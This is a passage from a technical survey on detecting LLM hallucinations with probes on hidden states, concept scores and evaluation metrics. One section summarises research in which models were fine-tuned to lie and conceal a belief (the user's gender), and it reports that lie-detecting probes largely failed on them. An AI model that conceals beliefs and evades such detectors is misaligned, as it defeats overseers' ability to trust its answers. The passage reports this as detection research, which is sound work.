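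A truth probe can add information even when the model isn't being deceptive. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* examined cases where a probe disagreed with the model's answer, and reported no notable group in which the model seemed to intend to deceive. The probe and the answer behaved like two different predictors, and combining them gave better results.

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that no probe can be right about every sentence in a language that can describe the probe, because that language includes the sentence "the probe will score this sentence as false." This rules out a perfect truth detector but doesn't limit accuracy on ordinary factual claims. Jansma's own small probe classified 94% of 36 new statements correctly.

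### Personas and models trained to lie

Models can assert falsehoods as part of a role. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives the example of a model that normally says the Earth orbits the Sun but says the Sun orbits the Earth when it plays Aristotle. In such a case, a truth probe could track either what the character would consider true or what is actually true.

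Truth probe readings mostly follow the role a model is told to play, according to *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Ghosh told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models judged 41–89% of the period's false beliefs to be true, compared with 3–6% without it, and the probe readings shifted in the same direction. But removing the truth directions reduced the role's effect on the answers by only 0–13%. A probe at the position of the generated answer correlated strongly with the answer (0.82 to 0.94) but accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident about the shift but less so about its mechanism.

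The removal result matters less for detecting hallucinations than for explaining them, because a probe's score can predict errors even if the model doesn't use the direction. The shift in readings is a more serious problem for detection. A user might write, "Since Marie Curie married in 1898, how old was she at her wedding?" If the probe follows what the conversation treats as true, it may approve an answer that accepts the false date. Developers should therefore include false premises and assigned roles in their test data.

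The UK AI Security Institute studied models trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, fine-tuned 13 models with about 27 billion parameters each to hide something when asked. One model, for example, treated the user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, for which guessing gives 0.5:

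| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Token probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The AUROC of the first probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It could still partly rank lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer suited the data. Fine-tuning wasn't the only cause, because this probe also did badly when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so its decline more likely came from the fine-tuning.

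Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on prompted lies in more capable models, so model size didn't appear to be the problem.

The finding about trained lying doesn't apply directly to hallucination, because a model that makes up a wedding date isn't concealing a belief. Hallucination researchers can check the date against a reference, so they don't have to establish what the model believes, which Cooney and colleagues found difficult. They still need to test a probe and reset its threshold after any fine-tuning. Unlike lie detection, hallucination detection also has to catch misconceptions, which even a perfect probe of the model's beliefs would miss.

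### Directions found without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that finds many directions at once, without labelled examples. It learns a large dictionary of directions d_j and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + Σ a_j d_j

Here b is a fixed vector and a_j is the activation of direction j, which is zero for most directions. Training minimises

‖h − (b + Σ a_j d_j)‖² + λ × (number of activations above zero)

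The first term penalises inaccurate approximations, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by examining the texts that activate it.

Finding the features for a particular concept still requires labels. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names.

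Suppose a feature is active on 85% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, so its separation score for players is 0.80. If its scores for films, cities and songs are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.30, its overall score is the lowest of the four, 0.30. Ferrando and colleagues chose the features with the highest overall scores, so a feature that worked only for players would rank below one that worked moderately well for all four types. They also excluded features that were often active on random text.

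The best features were in the middle layers. The "known entity" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the "unknown entity" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also checked the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown feature was active more often on these titles and the known feature less often.

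### Familiarity and the decision to decline

Familiarity is the most useful of these concepts for explaining hallucination, because there is evidence of a mechanism linking it to behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined to answer. It declined almost all of them when they strengthened the unknown feature, and far fewer when they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to that feature's direction. Strengthening the known feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent a birthplace or similar detail for a player who doesn't exist.

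The researchers had found these features in the base model, before chat training. They suggest that chat training, which taught the model to decline some questions, used an existing familiarity signal.

Familiarity with a name also affects how the model recalls facts. Attention heads are components that copy information between tokens. In Gemma 2, certain heads in the later layers move facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads give more weight to known names. Strengthening the unknown feature reduced that weight even for a famous name, so the feature appears to influence both whether the model answers and what it can retrieve.

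The shifts were about twice as large as the hidden states, whereas the original test of concept vectors used small changes. Shifts along randomly chosen features served as a control, which makes it less likely that any large shift would have the same effect. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, describe a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a tendency to decline is active by default and features for known entities suppress it. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations occur when this suppression goes wrong. For example, if the model is asked what year Marie Curie married, her name could be familiar enough to stop it from declining even if it hasn't learned the answer. It would then produce a plausible year.

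*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested a larger model, Gemma-4-12B, using questions in Polish about athletes. The familiarity direction was the mean hidden state for 42 well-known athletes minus the mean for obscure and invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way cut refusals about the obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random shifts of the same size never caused a refusal, but they made the text incoherent, so they are a weak control.

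Familiarity and refusal seem to be separate signals in this model. Brzezinka fitted another direction, in a later layer, to the difference between refused and answered questions. Its cosine similarity with the familiarity direction was only −0.14. Steering against this refusal direction halved refusals about unfamiliar athletes, but steering towards it didn't make the model decline questions about famous ones.

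The experiment used the same athletes to fit and test the directions, and it changed the hidden states throughout the answer. It therefore shows that familiarity can control refusals, but not that the model's own familiarity signal normally does.

The link to refusals also varies between models:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | strengthening the unknown feature causes almost 100% refusals |
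| Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | similar pattern, weaker effects |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | known-entity features suppress a default tendency to decline |
| Gemma-4-12B | steering moves refusals up to 100% or down to zero |
| Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B | probes can measure familiarity, but the models never declined |

Each of the three models in the last row gave 1,600 answers without refusing, including 400 about invented people and places. Yet probes on these models separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the letters of the name reached 0.79, so spelling explains only part of this result. A detector could read this familiarity signal and warn the user even when the model answers.

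Steering results also need careful scoring. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B that were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Steering along any of them made most wrong answers start like refusals, often with the word "As". Only about a third of the texts became full refusals, and Kazei got the same rate by forcing the model to begin with those words. Steering the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. In this model, the directions seem to affect how an answer opens more than they affect the model's knowledge. Because all three directions worked, steering alone can't show which one is the "real" one.

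### What familiarity misses

A model can recognise a person but lack the fact in question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on associations with the subject from those that don't. Hallucinations without such associations have similar hidden states, so a model trained to decline some questions that cause them also learns to decline others. After this training, the model declined only 28% of the questions that cause hallucinations based on associations. Training on questions of that kind raised the rate only to 33%, because the hidden states had no common pattern. The invented wedding date is probably a hallucination based on associations.

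Brzezinka also tested how well familiarity predicts wrong answers. On Bielik-11B, the familiarity probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.81 for semantic entropy. On PLLuM-12B, the figures were 0.72 and 0.78. The probe did better on Qwen3-14B, with 0.91 against 0.81, but that model answered mostly correctly for only 7 of 240 entities, so the comparison is very uncertain. The probe needs no generated answer, while semantic entropy needed five.

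What a familiarity probe measures also depends on the model. Brzezinka trained probes to separate popular Polish entities from invented ones, then compared their scores for real entities with Wikipedia page views. The average correlation was 0.28 to 0.57 in models adapted to Polish and at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the probe distinguishes real names from invented ones, but its scores indicate little about how well known a real entity is. A developer who needs to measure degrees of familiarity should test the probe on obscure real entities as well as invented ones.

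### Uncertainty

Researchers use several contrasts to train uncertainty probes. Semantic entropy probes, described in the previous section, learn from disagreement between sampled answers. Ferrando and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers from a chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, leaving out refusals. They looked for features whose average activation before the answer differed most between the two groups.

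The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so "uncertainty" is a plausible name for it. This evidence doesn't establish that the feature causes the model to make or avoid errors.

Kazei's results suggest that some models have a much more general signal of this kind than others. On two sets of trivia questions, a probe for correct answers on Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than classifiers that saw only the question. When Kazei tested the probe on a different dataset, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. Probes on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of that advantage. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because moving to Qwen3-4B changed the result by less than two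 points. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, but didn't test whether this caused the difference.

Another contrast is between questions that have an answer and questions that don't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used it on ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They computed a margin from the scores the model gives to possible first tokens:

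margin = (highest score for a token that starts an answer) − (highest score for a token that starts an abstention)

A positive margin means the model favors answering. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models answered these questions despite having information that should have led them to abstain.

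To find out why, the researchers split the margin into contributions from individual parts of the model. They trained an adjustable gate on each part to identify those that mattered most, typically about 5% of the total. Parts that favoured answering tended to act earlier, while those that favoured abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

Amplifying these parts provided a causal test:

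| Parts amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| those that favour abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| those that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Both changes had the expected effect, but each reduced one kind of error and increased the other. A small classifier that read the separate contributions did better, raising decision accuracy from about 69% to 81%. It also improved on the margin by an average of 6.3 points on two new datasets in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. This is some of the best evidence that such signals exist in models above 10 billion parameters.

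Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions with a correct answer. Their classifier might abstain when asked what Marie Curie would have thought of smartphones, but there is no evidence that it would detect the wrong wedding date.

### Reliance on a document or on memory

To assess source faithfulness, it would be useful to probe for whether the model takes a detail from the supplied document or from its training data. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which different attention heads handled these two sources. This separation would make a probe plausible, but it doesn't establish that one direction can measure reliance on the document.

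Two of their own datasets contain questions about documents, some of which lack the information needed to answer. The margin's AUROC for recognising such cases ranged from 0.64 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset to 0.91 for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the other. These scores measure how well the margin detects whether a document is sufficient, which is a different concept from whether the model relies on it. A model can answer from memory even when the document contains the answer.

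To train a reliance probe, a developer could create conflicts between a document and the model's memory. If the model has no document and gives 1895 as the year the Curies married, the developer could supply a text with the year changed to 1897 and ask again. An answer of 1897 would count as reliance on the document, and 1895 as reliance on memory. Steering towards "document" should then make 1897 more common. The developer would also need to test the probe on unaltered documents, because it might learn to detect the conflict itself and fail when the document and memory agree.

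Even an accurate probe reading would need interpretation. Relying on memory is a warning sign when a model summarizes a contract, but memory may be the better source when the model answers a general question and the web page it was given is unreliable.

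## Adding concept probes to a detection toolkit

A toolkit that reads several named concepts from a model's hidden states and combines them into a hallucination score is still a design proposal. None of the toolkits described earlier lists this feature, but researchers have built detectors that contain parts of the design. Their results are the best available guide to how well it might work.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one score

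The closest published detector combines two concepts, semantic uncertainty and verbal uncertainty. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures the first as semantic entropy and defines the second as the doubt that an answer's wording conveys. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has more verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". A language model rates the doubt in several sampled answers, and the average rating is the verbal uncertainty score. A logistic regression then turns the two scores into a probability of hallucination. An answer is most suspicious when the samples disagree but their wording sounds sure.

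This table gives the AUROC of each score and of the combination. The last column, from another experiment in the same paper, is the share of questions the model declined:

| Model | Dataset | Semantic only | Verbal only | Combined | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 | 42.8% |
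| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 | 6.1% |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Open | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 | 37.1% |

The combination beat the better single score in eight of the nine cases, but the average gain was only 0.018. Part of that gain may come from recognising refusals, which express a lot of doubt and which the study counts as not hallucinated. For all three models, adding verbal uncertainty to semantic entropy helped most on the dataset where the model refused most often, and least where it refused least often. A simple filter for phrases such as "I don't know" might produce some of the same gain.

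The scores in the table come from sampled text. Ji and colleagues also trained two probes to predict these scores from the hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. On Llama, this version had an AUROC of 0.735 on TriviaQA, 0.572 on NQ-Open and 0.748 on PopQA. It beat a single probe for semantic entropy by 0.03 to 0.07, but scored 0.06 lower than the sampled version on TriviaQA and 0.09 lower on NQ-Open. This is the closest precedent for the proposed toolkit, but it doesn't show whether named concepts are worth using, because the main comparison has no probe trained directly on hallucination labels.

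### Sparse features that get their names afterwards

Other detectors use the features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers select the features that best predict hallucination and then work out what those features represent. With a concept probe, they define the concept first.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, ranked the features of Gemma 2 9B by how strongly each one favours a wrong answer over the correct one:

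C_j = a_j × d_j·(U_wrong − U_correct)

Here a_j is the feature's activation, d_j is its direction, and U_wrong and U_correct are the vectors the model uses to score the two answer tokens. If a feature has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation raises the wrong token's score by 0.3 and lowers the correct token's by 0.1, then C_j = 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8.

A logistic regression on the top 100 features reached an AUROC of 0.929 on HaluEval and 0.804 on TriviaQA, which wasn't in the training data. SAPLMA scored 0.791 and 0.643. HaloScope, the best of the other detectors, also reads hidden states and scored 0.844 and 0.789, so the regression's lead over it fell from 0.085 on HaluEval to 0.015 on TriviaQA. The paper gives two different accuracies for the same detector on HaluEval, 82.8% and 85.6%.

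One of the selected features was most active when the answer replaced a year with 1993, and another when the answer confused famous people in the same field, such as Newton and Einstein. These feature names describe what an error looks like but give little information about its cause, so they are of limited use in choosing a remedy.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a similar detector for source faithfulness, called RAGLens. It takes each feature's highest activation over the tokens of an answer, x_j, and keeps the features that are most informative about the labels. It then fits a generalised additive model:

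log(p / (1 − p)) = β + Σ f_j(x_j)

Each f_j is a curve fitted to one feature. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. With curves, a feature can start to matter only above a certain level, and the developer can still see what each feature contributes. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, this model did better than logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron and XGBoost.

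RAGLens detected hallucinations in Llama-2-7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.841 on RAGTruth and 0.876 on Dolly, another set of document-based answers. The best earlier method scored 0.746 and 0.795. GPT-5 described each feature from 24 examples. One feature appears to respond to unsupported numbers and times, such as an age that the source doesn't give.

RAGLens transferred well only from varied training data. A version trained on RAGTruth, which covers three tasks, had an AUROC of 0.802 on the summarisation dataset AggreFact, close to the 0.833 of a version trained on AggreFact. The version trained on AggreFact scored only 0.533 on RAGTruth.

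Neither paper's main comparison includes a regularised linear probe on the same hidden states, and other research suggests that such a probe would be a strong competitor. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse features looked promising for spotting spurious patterns and poor datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), the best sparse features recognised unanswerable questions with about 80% accuracy, compared with 90% for linear probes. A concept-based toolkit should therefore use linear probes by default. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to label.

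### The parts of the design

Each concept needs a dataset and a written definition. Three concepts could start with these:

| Concept | Definition | Where the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity, u | the model gets every test fact about the entity wrong | last token of the name |
| Uncertainty, s | sampled answers to the question differ in meaning | last token of the question |
| Conflict with the source, c | the supplied text contradicts the claim | last token of the claim |

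Small changes in a definition can change what the detector catches. With this definition, c should stay low for the claim about Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize, which the one-sentence source doesn't mention. A developer who needs to check that claims are faithful to the source should use the definition "the text does not support the claim" instead.

An entailment classifier is the safer choice for the third score until someone has validated a probe for it. Simple measures of the text may also help. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) calculates the share of entities in a passage that also occur in the source, and the number that don't.

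One run of the model over the question and answer can supply the hidden states for every probe. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, does this for six methods. It stores hidden states from four layers, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the model, and using all four raised AUROC by 0.017 over the best single layer. But *PARALLAX* pools each layer's hidden states over the answer, which would mix the state at the end of a name with those from the rest of the answer. A concept-based toolkit should store separate vectors for the positions its probes need. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three positions at four layers take about 98 kilobytes per answer, or 98 megabytes for 1,000 answers.

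The toolkit must also record the model version, layer and token position for each probe. *Grounding Probes* (2026) adds numeric precision, because each of its probes works with only one precision. The record should also include the means and standard deviations used to standardise the hidden states. A probe returns a number for any vector of the right length, so a mismatch would produce wrong scores without an error message. The software should compare the record with the running model and return an error instead of a score if they differ.

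The concept scores then need calibration against concept labels, so that a calibrated unfamiliarity of 0.9 means about nine in ten entities with that score fit the definition. TruthTorchLM's supervised calibration uses labels for correct and wrong answers, so applying it to unfamiliarity scores would turn them into estimates of whether the answer is true. The toolkit should calibrate the concept scores separately and use hallucination labels only for the final score.

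The last part is the rule that combines the scores, which depends on how the developer wants to use them.

### Separate scores, a regression or a diagnosis

The easiest option is to add each concept as a separate detector. In TruthTorchLM, a developer would write a `forward` function for each concept and reverse the score to get a truth value. The three functions should share the stored hidden states, or the model may have to process the same answer three times. The developer would need hallucination labels only to test the scores. But users would see three numbers with no overall verdict. Yaldiz and colleagues suggest averaging as one way to combine detectors, but this would give every concept the same weight.

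A small regression can learn how much weight to give each concept. It outputs a single probability, and the developer can see which concept contributed most. It needs labelled answers from the intended use, because the right weights for a trivia chatbot may be wrong for a contract assistant. Existing software only partly covers this step. *lmprobe* can train probes on stored hidden states and combine them, but it trains all the probes in a combination on the same label.

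Concept scores can also help a system choose a remedy after another detector has flagged an answer:

| Reading | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| high unfamiliarity | search for evidence about the entity, then answer again |
| high uncertainty | sample more answers, or abstain |
| high conflict with the source | return to the relevant passage and correct the claim |
| all low | check the claim against outside evidence |

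Some evidence suggests that more detailed feedback helps. Xiong and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B to revise its answers after a warning from RAGLens. In a sample of 45 answers, human annotators found hallucinations in 71% of the originals, 62% of the versions revised after a general warning, and 56% of those revised after feedback that pointed to specific tokens. The improvements were smaller when LLMs judged all 450 answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rate fell from 38% to 36% after the general warning and 34% after the token-level feedback. The experiment tested feedback about where an error was, so it remains uncertain whether knowing the cause would help.

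Shifting the hidden states is a less promising remedy. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models with up to 7 billion parameters along the direction of a hallucination probe, but this failed to correct hallucinations in any of them. Ji and colleagues reduced confident errors by steering models towards verbal uncertainty, but mainly because the models then expressed doubt or declined to answer. A model that lacks a fact needs new evidence to answer correctly.

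The most sensible first use of concept probes is diagnosing errors. A direct hallucination probe can decide whether to flag an answer, so a poor reading from a concept probe leads to the wrong remedy but doesn't hide the error.

### An invented example

Suppose a regression has learned this rule. The weights and scores are invented, and they don't come from any experiment:

z = −2 + 2u + 1.5s + c

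p = sigmoid(z)

A user asks about an obscure chemist, and the model makes up a birthplace. The scores are u = 0.9, s = 0.7 and c = 0.1, so

z = −2 + 1.8 + 1.05 + 0.1 = 0.95

and p ≈ 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the toolkit flags the answer. Unfamiliarity contributes the most, 1.8, so the system searches for evidence about the chemist.

Another user asks when Marie Curie married. The model knows her name, repeats the same year in every sample and has no source to contradict. The scores are u = 0.1, s = 0.2 and c = 0.1, so

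z = −2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = −1.4

and p ≈ 0.20. The toolkit accepts the answer. If the model wrote 1895, that is the right decision. But if it has learned the misconception that the Curies married in 1898, it can produce exactly the same scores, and the false date escapes. A lower threshold would flag both answers. A more complex rule wouldn't help either, because no rule can separate two answers that have the same inputs.

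Real data show the same weakness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested detectors on hallucinations based on associations, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. On Llama-3-8B's answers, the subject's popularity separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.48, and token probability did so with 0.49, both close to guessing. Popularity and token probability are only rough substitutes for u and s, however. Such errors are also common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of all answers and nearly 30% of wrong answers about the most popular subjects in the study.

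The invented weights can also miss a contradicted claim. If the source clearly contradicts a claim about a familiar person and the model is certain, then u = 0, s = 0 and c = 1. This gives z = −1 and p ≈ 0.27, so the toolkit doesn't flag the claim. A law firm would need a much larger weight for c, or a rule that flags any clear contradiction regardless of the other scores.

### Readable reasons and lost signal

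The strongest practical argument for concept scores is that someone can act on them, because a high unfamiliarity score suggests what to look up.

The regression should also need fewer hallucination labels, because it fits four numbers, while a linear probe on a 4,096-entry hidden state fits 4,097. Lee and colleagues' three-direction probe did better than a full probe only when labels were scarce. Their directions came from hallucination labels, so directions for named concepts might do worse. The concept probes need labels too, but some of these are easy to get, because a program can check a model's answers about an entity against a database.

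Concept scores might also transfer better to new subjects, because an invented drug and an invented footballer are both unfamiliar, even if the resulting errors look different. Ji and colleagues found similar directions for verbal uncertainty in three question-answering datasets, but all three consist of short factual questions, so this is only modest evidence.

The main objection is that three scores may discard useful information. If all the probes read the same hidden state h and the regression uses their raw scores, before any sigmoid, the rule in the example becomes

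z = (2w_u + 1.5w_s + w_c)·h + constant

A linear combination of concept scores is another linear probe. A probe trained directly on hallucination labels could learn the same weights or better ones, so it should do at least as well when there are plenty of labels from the intended use. Concept scores can improve on it only in other conditions, such as when labels are scarce, the data changes or the concept probes use positions that the direct probe doesn't.

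Concept bottleneck models are classifiers that first predict named concepts and then use only those predictions to reach a decision. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) notes that they often do worse than ordinary classifiers. Its image classifier closed most of the gap by using a large set of concepts that GPT-3 proposed. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen et al., 2024) reports results competitive with ordinary models on text classification. The loss in performance is therefore avoidable in some tasks, but a hallucination detector may need far more than three concepts, which would make it harder to interpret and require more labels.

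A readable reason can also be wrong. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage, in which a concept score carries information about the final label that isn't part of the concept's meaning. For example, an "unfamiliarity" score could start to respond to long answers because they contain more errors. Leakage happens particularly when developers train the concept detectors and the final classifier together. Training the concept probes first, without hallucination labels, and then freezing their weights removes that cause, but the probes could still learn accidental patterns in their training data, such as unusual spelling.

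Errors in the probes also add up. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that mistakes in concept labels written by a language model can spread through the whole system. In the invented example, suppose each score is typically off by 0.2. If the errors are independent, z is typically off by

0.2 × √(2² + 1.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.54

and the probability of 0.72 could easily have been 0.60 or 0.82. If all three errors have the same sign, z is off by 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, and the range widens to between 0.51 and 0.86. Errors in the same direction are plausible because the probes read hidden states from the same run.

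Finally, each language model needs its own probes. *Grounding Probes* reports that extracting hidden states again takes less than an hour per model on an A100, a common data-centre processor. The labels may take more work, because a person who is unfamiliar to one model may be familiar to another. The developer has to test each model's knowledge and repeat the sampling for uncertainty. But the developer can reuse hallucination labels by running the new model over the old answers, since a false date is false whichever model wrote it.

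### The deciding experiment

To find out whether named concepts improve detection, a developer should compare three detectors on the same labelled answers:

- a direct probe, which is a regularised logistic regression on the stored hidden states
- a regression on the three concept scores alone
- a regression on the direct probe's score and the three concept scores together

The answers should come from the model under study, and no question or entity should appear in both training and test data. The developer should train the concept probes on separate data and freeze them before using any hallucination labels. The direct probe must receive hidden states from the same layers and positions as the concept probes, or it could perform worse only because it has less information. In the third detector, the direct probe's scores for the training answers should come from cross-validation. A probe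 is more accurate on answers it was trained on, so the regression would otherwise give the direct probe too much weight.

One type of hallucination should be held out of the training data. Association-based errors are a good choice because they are common for popular subjects and difficult to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* identifies them by blocking attention from the subject's tokens. An error counts as association-based if this changes the model's output probabilities more than it does for the average correct answer. The study's data for Llama-3-8B contain 1,406 such errors, 7,381 other errors and 3,506 correct answers.

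The developer would train all three detectors on correct answers and the other errors, then test them on the association-based errors and new correct answers. In the original study, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.93 on the other errors but only 0.69 on association-based ones, even though it was trained on the same type of error in each case. A detector that reached 0.75 without training on any association-based errors would therefore be a notable success. Failure wouldn't rule out transfer to easier types, so the developer should repeat the test, leaving other types, such as contradictions of a source, out of the training data.

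The comparison should include some simpler methods. Roy and colleagues found that output confidence beat probes on every model they tested above 410 million parameters, by up to 0.157. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that adding a prompt about the task before reading the hidden states made probes much better, particularly with little training data or under distribution shift. A regression on three random directions would show whether the named concepts matter or whether any three numbers from the hidden states would work as well.

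The developer should repeat the comparison with 50, 200, 1,000 and 4,000 labelled answers to test the claim about labels. The test set also has to be large enough to measure AUROC precisely. At an AUROC of about 0.70, testing on 200 errors and 200 correct answers gives a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.05, and using 1,000 of each narrows it to about ±0.02.

These results would lead to different designs:

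| Result | Design |
|---|---|
| the combined detector beats the direct probe on the type left out | use both for detection |
| concept scores win only when labels are scarce | start with concepts, then switch to a direct probe |
| the direct probe matches the combined detector throughout | use concepts only for diagnosis |
| all three do badly on the type left out | send those questions to an evidence check |

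A concept score that doesn't improve detection could still point to the right remedy, so diagnosis needs a separate experiment. The developer could randomly split the flagged answers into two groups, applying the remedy that the concept scores select to each answer in the first group and searching for evidence for every answer in the second. The developer would then count the errors that remain in each group.

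## Testing whether a detector works

Tests of similar detectors can produce very different results. RAGTruth contains answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents, labeled by human annotators. *PARALLAX* tested 22 detectors on it, several of them probes, and all scored an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. *Grounding Probes* reports 0.879 to 0.894 for linear probes on the same dataset. To judge such results, a reader needs to know how the researchers measured performance, which simpler methods they tried and how they split the data.

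### Four numbers to ask for

AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate are both useful, because detectors with the same AUROC can catch different shares of hallucinations at the threshold used in practice. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 for both token entropy and semantic entropy, but at a 10% false positive rate, token entropy caught 30% of the hallucinated entities and semantic entropy caught 39%.

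The third is calibration error, which matters if users will read the scores as probabilities. The tester sorts the answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are hallucinated:

calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) · |s_k − r_k|

- n_k is the number of answers in bin k, and N is the total.
- s_k is the average score in the bin.
- r_k is the share of the bin's answers that are hallucinated.

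Suppose a detector gives 60 answers an average score of 0.10, and 12 of them (20%) are hallucinated. It gives another 40 answers an average score of 0.70, and 20 of them (50%) are hallucinated. The gaps between average score and hallucination rate are 0.10 and 0.20, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good calibration. A detector that gives every supported answer 0.8 and every hallucinated one 0.9 ranks them perfectly, but its scores can't be used as probabilities because none of the answers scored 0.8 are hallucinated.

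*Grounding Probes* reports calibration errors of 0.073 to 0.088 for all tasks combined and up to 0.121 for a single task. The training procedure probably contributed to these errors because it gave hallucinated and supported responses equal total weight, although only 34.9% of the test responses were hallucinated.

The fourth number is a confidence interval. A common method, the bootstrap, randomly draws a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUROC. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the smallest model in *Grounding Probes*, the interval runs from 0.865 to 0.892 on 2,700 responses. But RAGTruth has six responses to each prompt, so these come from about 450 prompts, and a confusing document could cause errors in all six responses. Drawing whole prompts instead of single responses would account for this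 and would probably widen the interval. Claims from the same biography should also be drawn together.

Reusing a test set also inflates scores. *Grounding Probes* scored about 944 configurations on its test set. To estimate the inflation, it chose the best of 84 combinations on one half of the data and scored that combination on the other half. The inflation was only 0.002 AUROC, but it could be much larger on a test set of 80 answers.

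### Base rates and false alarms

How far a user can trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of items that are hallucinated. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The best probe of Obeso and colleagues caught 72% of hallucinated entities in long factual answers at a 10% false positive rate. This is what those rates would mean for 1,000 entities:

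| Base rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 10 | 99 | 7 of 106 (7%) |
| 5% | 36 of 50 | 95 | 36 of 131 (27%) |
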